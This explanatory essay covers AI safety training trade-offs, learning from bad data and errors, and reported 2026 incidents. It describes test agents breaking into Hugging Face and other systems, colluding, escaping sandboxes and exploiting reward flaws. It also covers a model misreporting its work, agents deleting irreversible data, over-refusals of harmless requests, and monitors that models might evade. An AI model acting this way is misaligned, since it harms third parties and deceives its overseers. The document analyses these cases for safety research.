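If a new assistant gives fewer unsafe answers and also refuses fewer harmless requests, the old one could have been both safer and more helpful. There may still be a point beyond which improving one makes the other worse.

Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same question about a toxic chemical. For 990 of them the answer would be harmless, but the other ten want to poison someone. An assistant that sees only the question has to treat them all alike. Answering in full helps the ten poisoners, and refusing fails the other 990 people. More training can't solve this, because nothing in the question distinguishes the two groups. A safe completion reduces the loss by giving everyone a general explanation, but a toxicologist who needs the exact dose still wouldn't get it.

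The trade-off also appears among the better systems. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the feedback model was rewarded for the quality of the final answer instead of the improvement. This version had fewer needless refusals than the main version (6.7% versus 7.6%) but more unsafe answers (8.4% versus 3.7%).

None of these systems is perfectly safe, even on the test prompts. The rates also give every error equal weight, as mistake bounds do, so an insult and a usable recipe for a weapon each count as one unsafe answer.

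### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Training an assistant to be safer could make it worse at mathematics or science, even if it doesn't refuse more requests. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found such losses only in their smaller models. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better on standard language tests after training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

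In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large losses in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They further trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. One dataset contained short, direct refusals, and another contained long reasoning before each response.

| Stage | Accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
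|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more harmful. Training it on short refusals reversed this but left it worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But the safety data contained no ordinary reasoning problems, so the model may have forgotten some of what it had learned, as the Pong agent did.

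Safety training may also weaken reasoning because the examples come from other models or from people, and don't resemble what the model itself would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original short refusals reduced the model's reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten ones reduced it only to 48.7%, so rewriting prevented about three-quarters of the loss. The average share of safe answers on three tests was 96.3% with the rewritten examples and 99.5% with the originals. For two other datasets, rewriting prevented 58% and 20% of the loss and left safety almost unchanged on the same tests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety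 data.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. They claim that their method effectively eliminates this tax. They train on safety and reasoning together and compare the directions in which each would change the model. If the model would reason better by moving east, and the safety update points three steps west and four steps north, the method removes the three steps west and keeps the four north.

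Sun and colleagues report better safety without loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But their calculation accounts only for the immediate, first-order effect of each update, and it protects only the reasoning that the training examples represent. They also choose the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so the tasks with the worst conflict may get the least protection. If a safety update directly opposed reasoning, the method would remove the whole update, and the model would learn nothing about safety from that step. The method therefore works to the extent that there is a way to improve safety without harming reasoning.

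The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety always reduces usefulness. Evidence from reasoning models supports this, since how much usefulness they lost depended heavily on the training data.

### Whether training teaches the boundary or the reason

Some assistants behave as the Upstate Weekly News essay describes, following a boundary without understanding the reason for it. o3 refused after a change in wording that did not affect how dangerous the information was. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, because the reply might seem discriminatory. A model that understood why discrimination is harmful would have no reason to refuse.

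Zhang and colleagues compared verdicts with explanations. In one test, they told an untrained conversation model whether its draft was unsafe or a needless refusal, using labels that were always correct, but gave it no case-specific advice. In another, an untrained feedback model wrote its own advice, although its diagnoses were correct only about 64% of the time on OR-Bench. Needless refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 28.2% with the correct labels and to 18.3% with the less reliable advice. They suggest that a model is reluctant to write something that looks risky unless it also gets a reason.

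The labels worked better against unsafe answers, which averaged 7.0% with labels and 13.4% with advice. A label alone may be enough to stop an assistant from answering, while getting it to answer takes an explanation. Both tests used feedback on a single draft, so they don't show what a model would learn from explanations during training.

Training models on examples that include reasons has had mixed results. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with the original data, a model trained on short refusals gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the questions in one safety test. The rate was 17.1% after training on examples of reasoning from written policies, and 40.0% after training on examples of assessing the harm of each request. The main comparison didn't count needless refusals, so training on short refusals may have done well partly because it taught the model to refuse too much. The datasets also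 differ in ways other than their use of reasons.

A model may already know the reasons for refusing harmful requests before safety training begins. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to make a model refuse such requests effectively, and they suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. This would explain how a model can learn what to refuse from a few refusals that give no reasons, but not whether it uses its knowledge of harm in cases unlike the examples. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that although researchers have linked refusals to particular components in some models, this doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added to the model.

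In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic largely sides with the essay. It favours explained values and judgement over strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous requests. One example of a strict rule is to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. Anthropic worries that a model which follows this rule even when it doesn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user's needs. The evasive assistants of 2022 had a very similar habit. The constitution states what Anthropic intends and is not itself evidence that the approach works.

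Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that even well-explained prohibitions are not enough. Training that only steers a system away from harm can make it compliant without making it constructive, and leaves a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They want systems to also support human flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose for themselves. They propose this as a complement to safety work, and suggest that a system with a positive aim might avoid some harms, such as flattering its users, that developers now have to correct one at a time.

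The field's measurements support part of their criticism. An assistant that praises every terrible business plan could score perfectly on both unsafe answers and over-refusal without being aligned. But a positive aim is harder to train for. Graders can recognise instructions for a bomb without anyone building one, while they may not be able to tell whether advice improved someone's life until that person has followed it. Laukkonen and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about what a good life is, and that a system promoting one version of it could become paternalistic.

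## Language models that learn from bad examples and from their own errors

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training mainly activates knowledge of harm that a model already has. A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in billions of words of text. Much of this text comes from the web and includes insults, scams and bad advice, so a model can be trained on many errors without making any of them itself.

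Developers can leave bad text in a language model's training data, remove it or label it. Researchers have tried all three, and their results help show whether training on bad examples makes a model behave better. Other studies look at *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps and make their own errors.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, to make up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They expected the 4chan text to give the models a clearer internal concept of toxicity.

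A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Let vᵢ be the direction of concept i, with length 1. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept i as

the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

Overlap matters for *steering*, a technique that pushes the model's internal numbers away from the toxicity direction while it writes. If this direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for medical terms, a push of 10 units away from toxicity also moves the model 8 units away from medical terms. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves only 2 units. In a tiny test network, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more than the others did, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap.

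The table shows the language models' results on two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better throughout.

| Training text and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% forum text, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
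| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% forum text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The forum text made the model more toxic without steering but helped reduce toxicity with it. Since steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, the fairest comparison is between models with similar prediction errors. The model trained with forum text needed only weak steering to match or beat the clean model under medium steering. When both were steered one level more strongly, the forum-text model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on the other test, so the size of the benefit depends on the prompts.

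The forum text also lowered toxicity under two ordinary training methods. After training on good example answers, toxicity on ToxiGen was 37.6 with 10% forum text and 39.3 without it. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it was 27.5 with forum text and 38.9 without. Exposure to toxic text may help more when training contrasts good answers with bad ones, although the two methods also used different data.

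Under steering, the benefit was greatest with about 10% forum text and shrank beyond that. Evidence that forum text protects against deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the model trained with forum text and on 46% against the clean model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

### Taking dangerous text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took the opposite approach to biology that could help someone build a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered the training text in two stages:

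1. A keyword search picks out documents that contain at least two terms from a list.
2. A classifier, which learned from examples labelled by experts, reads those documents and decides which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

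Filtering helped most against attempts to undo the protection. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and train it further on dangerous material. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats.

The filtered models are evidence against the Upstate Weekly News essay's claim that safety must be learned through mistakes, because they became safer without making dangerous errors or reading about the danger. But filtering gave them no reason to refuse, and they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A cooking robot that had never read about peanuts couldn't make peanut sauce from memory, but it could follow a recipe a guest handed it. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested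 withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the information.

The two studies are compatible because they removed different things. An attacker needs laboratory details to do harm, and most users don't need them. A model that can't recognise an insult, however, may write one without any sign that something is wrong.

### When bad examples spread

Bad examples can also do much more damage than their subject would suggest. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* well-behaved models (trained them further) on a narrow set of answers containing code with security holes.

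Models trained on examples of insecure code wrote insecure code themselves, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling replies to general questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the code in the examples was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

The last comparison is the most informative. The models saw insecure code in both cases, so seeing errors was not enough to make them worse. The difference came from how the examples presented the errors. An assistant that gives insecure code to someone who wanted a working program is treating that person badly, and the model may have learned this general behaviour along with the code. An assistant that supplies the same code for a security class is doing what the user asked.

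The experiment is evidence against the idea that errors are useful in themselves. A robot that learned from a cook who secretly served spoiled fish might learn the cook's disregard for the guests.

### Labelling an error and rewarding it

The way training works explains why a label makes such a difference. Suppose x is a user's request for a program and y is an insecure program. Reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction that increases

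reward × log P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. A negative reward, like the penalties for blocked moves in Pong, therefore makes the insecure program less likely.

Training by imitation increases log P(y | x), the log-probability of answer y given prompt x, for every example. This has the same immediate effect as giving each example a reward of 1, whatever the developers think of its content, so adding bad answers without comment rewards the model for producing them.

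Labelling an example of insecure code changes what training makes more likely. If the request says the code is for a security class, training makes insecure code more likely in that context. If the word "insecure" follows the code, training makes the model more likely to produce that word after such code, so it gets better at recognising the error. Neither change directly makes insecure code more likely for a user who wants a working program, but either could have some indirect effect there because the model uses the same parameters in all these contexts.

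Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared removing, rewriting and labelling harmful text. They rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. All the models then received ordinary safety training. Almost every harmful request failed after that, so the models would have looked equally good on the usual safety scores for chat assistants.

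The differences appeared after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds something to the row before it.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus moderately harmful text, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
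| Plus conversations that refuse the most harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts on why such acts are wrong | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers inside harmful text | About 8% |

Removing every harmful document made the model slightly less safe than leaving them all in. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because Maini and colleagues measured whether the model would go along with harmful requests, while *Deep Ignorance* measured what the model knew.

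The improvement from 43.8% to 20.0% came from texts that another model had written about harmful subjects. The texts treated those subjects carefully and often gave reasons, so the improvement supports the essay's view that a system should learn why a boundary exists. But the model learned this by reading about other people's errors. The texts also increased the amount and variety of safety material, so the results don't show how much the reasons contributed.

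Maini and colleagues labelled harmful passages by inserting a special warning marker at random points, at about 5% of the positions, and never put one in safe passages. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would assign the marker about a 5% chance of coming next while writing something harmful, and almost no chance otherwise. A program can use this probability to detect harmful text as the model writes, by comparing several possible continuations and discarding the half in which a marker is most likely to come next.

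The markers worked much better when they were introduced in pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. Labels don't always help, though. Li and colleagues tested a method that writes "toxic" or "non-toxic" into the pretraining text and then asks the model for a non-toxic post. On ToxiGen, its toxicity score was 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the clean model, but on Real Toxicity Prompts the two scores were nearly the same, at 30.1 and 31.2.

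The safer models performed about as well as the others on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also showed no increase in needless refusals on 300 harmless prompts, although Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase elsewhere in the paper.

### Recovering from the same kind of error twice

Agents can sometimes correct their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 records of agents using websites and office software, and found 1,403 errors in them. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors, or 52%, without help. In one case, an agent booking a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and reopened the airline's page.

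To find out whether recovery helps with later errors, Duan and colleagues took each error that an agent had recovered from and paired it with every error that began afterwards in the same run. This gave 613 pairs:

| Later error | Pairs | Agent recovered from the later error |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% |
| All | 613 | 56.8% |

Duan and colleagues conclude that an agent can reuse what it learned from correcting a similar error. They find only limited evidence that this helps with other types of error, where the recovery rate of 47.5% is slightly below the rate for all errors.

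The figure of 76% could arise without any learning, however. Suppose half of all error types are easy, with a 90% chance of recovery every time, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The overall recovery rate is 50%. Among errors that an agent has already recovered from once, 90% are of an easy type, so the chance of recovering from another error of the same type is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

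If error types are unrelated, the chance for a different type stays at 50%. Selection alone would therefore produce a pattern much like the one in the table. A better test would compare later errors after a recovery with later errors of the same type after a failure to recover. The study doesn't report this comparison.

In 79.4% of same-type pairs where agents recovered both times, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one, which is somewhat more consistent with learning. But this figure includes ties, which must have been common because half of all recoveries in office tasks took two steps or fewer.

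In every same-type pair, the agent also repeated a kind of error it had already corrected in that run. Correcting the error hadn't taught the agent to avoid it, even if it had taught the agent how to recover.

### Lessons that last beyond one attempt

An agent normally loses what it learned when a session ends. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, developed a way to store lessons permanently:

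1. After a failure, the agent reviews the record of its attempt and works out what went wrong.
2. It writes up to 24 short examples of how to proceed correctly.
3. The system trains an *adapter* on these examples. This is a small set of extra parameters, and the original model stays unchanged.
4. The system stores the adapter and loads it when the agent retries the same task or fails at a similar one.

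The agent therefore imitates its corrections and not the failed attempt, which avoids rewarding the error.

Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that a model with 27 billion parameters had failed and gave them to it three more times. They compared using the stored lessons with letting the model try again, allowing up to two full attempts each time. A task counted as consistently solved only if the agent succeeded all three times.

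| Type of task | Past failures | Consistently solved by retrying | Consistently solved with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 101 | 7 | 20 |
| Work at a command line | 44 | 6 | 7 |
| Office work with email and calendars | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| All | 185 | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

Consistent success almost doubled, but most of the gain came from the research questions. The lessons added only one consistently solved command-line task, and 150 of the 185 failures still had no reliable solution.

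Some lessons carried over to tasks the agent hadn't seen. Kansal and colleagues stored lessons from 28 easier research questions and tested the agent on 86 harder ones. Its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2% with the lessons, while a second try without them would have raised it to only 43%. This result is better evidence of learning than the recovery rates within a single run, because it includes a comparison with retrying.

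The method depends on someone or something detecting the failure. On the research questions, a program compared the agent's answer with a known correct one. In everyday use, the agent would have to judge its own work or wait for a user to complain, and it could store a lesson based on a mistaken complaint.

The method is also poorly suited to irreversible errors, because the unchanged model tries every task first and the system loads a lesson only if it fails. This order protects the model's existing skills, since a lesson meant for another task makes it perform worse. But a cooking robot built this way would have to serve the peanut sauce again before it loaded the lesson about peanuts.

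### Noticing a mistake without correcting it

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, worked at a command line or analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one, and the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of those runs. Solving the task is a stricter standard for recovery than the one in *When to Intervene?*, where an agent could recover from an error and still fail the task.

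Agents succeeded about as often whether or not they had noticed their mistakes, as judged by other language models that read their written reasoning. In software tasks, they succeeded in 76% of runs either way. At the command line, they succeeded in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't.

The difference between the two kinds of task was much larger than the effect of noticing an error. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to feedback from the environment. A software agent can run tests to see whether its repair worked, so it may fix a problem without recognising that it caused it. At the command line, an agent may know that something is wrong but have no way to check a solution. They call these findings directional because the samples were small. The comparison is also observational, so a benefit from noticing could be hidden if, for example, agents notice the most serious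 mistakes more often.

Mistakes also tended to cluster. In software tasks, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Part of this difference is probably due to difficult tasks, where every step is more likely to fail. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that agents usually become more careful after an error.

A separate check for unsafe behaviour found 65 potentially harmful actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files. A language model judged 75% of them irreversible and none necessary for the task. In 97% of cases, the agents did not acknowledge any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

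Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. Even one such run shows the danger of learning only from final results. If developers trained the agent on whether it solved the task, they would reward the run despite the deletion and make similar deletions more likely.

Rahman and colleagues propose using a second model to find the mistakes. They trained a small one, called Scout, on more than 1,900 runs by other agents, with every step labelled right or wrong. During part of its training, Scout judged the runs itself and received a reward based on

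share of correct steps it recognised × share of wrong steps it recognised.

Suppose a run has 30 steps and three are wrong. A model that calls every step correct recognises 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the wrong ones, so the product of the two shares is zero. Their average would be 0.5, even though the model found none of the errors.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models. When it chose the best of several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. It learned from other agents' errors and its own wrong verdicts on old runs, neither of which could do new damage. But choosing among finished attempts comes too late if one has already deleted something important. To prevent that, Scout would have to check each action before the agent took it, which this test didn't examine.

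### Skill at a task and concern for people

The three studies of agents measured how well the agents completed tasks, so they provide little evidence about alignment. An agent that stops typing into the wrong box has become more competent, but not necessarily more aligned. The same method of storing lessons would work for an agent with a harmful goal. If it failed to break into a computer, it could review its attempt and do better next time. A robot that burned the peanut sauce could learn to make it perfectly without learning anything about the child's allergy.

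The studies of training data come closer to measuring alignment, because they tested toxicity, responses to harmful requests and behaviour outside the training examples. But they still measured only what a model writes, and a model can write the right thing for several reasons. The studies do cast doubt on the idea that a model has to learn from its own errors, since all the improvements came from text written by people or other models.

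None of these studies directly tested whether making a mistake teaches a model something about values that reading about the mistake doesn't. A study could do this with two copies of the same model. In a safe setting, one copy would make value-related mistakes, such as ignoring a user's stated wishes, and receive corrections. The other would read about those mistakes and receive the same corrections. If the first copy then behaved better than the second in unfamiliar situations, that would be evidence that making the mistakes taught it something extra.

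## Training runs of 2026 in which test agents reached real systems

Developers can apply the reply from oversight by letting a system make mistakes in a sealed place where nobody gets hurt. The cooking robot had a test kitchen, and an AI agent has a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where it can run programs without affecting anything outside. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that agents in their tests had broken into other people's computers.

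### A hacking test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to find out the most the models could do.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone. Both barriers failed, partly because the agents found unknown flaws in software they shared. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training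 for two weeks* (2026), they also got into four other services. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. At that point, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. On July 19, agents' activity inside OpenAI set off an alarm there. The next day, OpenAI's investigators connected the two events when they searched the agents' files and found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

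Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so the attack gained them nothing.

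The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Like a learner that isn't allowed to say "I don't know", the agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

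Some agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical. Another recognised that it shouldn't attack Hugging Face's real systems and paused, but when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission. The theorems about mentors assume an adviser whose answers are safe, but this agent accepted the answer of another agent taking part in the attack.

### Two months of warnings

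The agents had done similar things on a smaller scale since May. Late that month, an OpenAI team observed that some agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other in a shared internal system when they were missing a file for their task, and that some had reached the internet without permission.

On June 27 an alert led other staff to agents behaving this way in an ExploitGym evaluation, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. Security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The security staff then rebuilt the system and allowed evaluations to resume on July 7. The leaders of the response didn't realise how extensively the agents were communicating. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

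OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations.

### Claude models in a test that wasn't sealed

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the incidents happened in a test environment run by another organisation, which had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

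In the July 30 cases, the models were told that they had no internet access and that their surroundings were simulated. In one case, the made-up target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have seen evidence that the systems were real and explained it away. Anthropic also calls the models reckless because they were willing to do harm to solve a test.

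Practice can therefore create a danger, because a model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. This is harmless only if the belief is true. Anthropic now asks its testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing what the model can't do.

### What the models learned and what their developers learned

An evaluation measures a model without changing it, so only people learned from the attack at Hugging Face, not the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI shut that model down and locked away its parameters.

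The model had learned the wrong thing earlier, during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. It took control of parts of the computer it wasn't supposed to touch, changed the time and also received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one training run.

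These cases count against the idea that a system's own mistakes teach it what people want. The agents made many mistakes and received a lot of feedback, but the feedback scored the mistakes as successes, so training reinforced them.

This account of the cause comes from OpenAI. The training runs were outside the scope of METR's investigation, and the investigators didn't check OpenAI's claims about them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's questions for future inquiries include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

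Anthropic tested the same explanation in an experiment. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then put it into simulated situations like those of the summer. Another language model invented the results of its actions, so nothing it did could reach a real computer. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

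This comparison makes the experiment better evidence of a cause than OpenAI's review of past runs. But Anthropic concentrated the faulty environments on purpose, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few of them do in an ordinary training run. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause.

The developers made changes based on what they had learned:

- OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.
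- It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluations that involve tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Anthropic asks outside testers to check that every task can be solved, and to keep the sandbox offline unless the test requires the internet.
- In its own evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect and alerts a person.

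That last change resembles the Blocker from the Atari experiments and has a similar weakness. A model trained with this kind of classifier running could learn to get past it, as the Road Runner agent did. Anthropic therefore modified the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

Developers can also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks, which a limited number of employees had tried. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It published the post on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

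### What it cost to stop

Both companies interrupted their work several times in 2026:

| Time | What the company stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | It resumed from a version that hadn't yet learned to cheat in the ways it had noticed |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | It flagged over 10% of them and reinstated them once fixed |
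| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller runs continued, and the largest planned run was still on hold on August 26 |
| August | Anthropic reported pauses in cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, in riskier training environments | Evaluations and most training had resumed by August 31 |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | In October it described resuming with stronger defences |
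| September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It hopes to train new models from the same base |

In the February case, Anthropic had noticed the model addressing comments to a nonexistent reviewer and piling up caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. This kind of problem is the easiest to correct because a developer can undo three days of a model's learning by going back to a saved copy, whereas nobody can undo the copying of another company's data.

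OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not put a figure on the total. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also had to move its safety and alignment research into more secure environments. It gave this work priority, but the move probably delayed some research meant to make the models better aligned.

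The September pause began after an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to ask a public chatbot a question. GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

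OpenAI gave up a product when it cancelled the release, but it didn't have to choose between safety and alignment, because the model was worse on both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. In December OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to pass shared safety checks at successive levels of capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a model would pass.

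### A safety case before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to document why a reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, this document would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting.

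The timing of the proposed check matters because a check before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led it. The idea of checking earlier was not entirely new, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

The robot that gradually raised the oven temperature had something like a safety case, because it could show that each step was safe before taking it. It relied on a known limit on how fast smoke could increase, and AI developers have nothing comparable. OpenAI calls AI safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

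### Evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen

A safety case has to cover behaviour that hasn't happened yet. The argument could be that the model can't do serious harm, that the safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

The July attack makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's strongest models are unable to do harm. Their successors will probably be better at hacking, so developers will have to rely more on the other two arguments.

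Developers can test their safeguards by ordering a model to escape. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company's strongest models attacked its rebuilt systems in such a test. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Oversight works as intended here, because the dangerous attempts are deliberate and developers can repair each weakness before a real run.

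A test without any escapes is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose testers run 10,000 agents and none gets out. They can then be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of 10,000 clean runs would be

0.9997^10,000 ≈ 5%.

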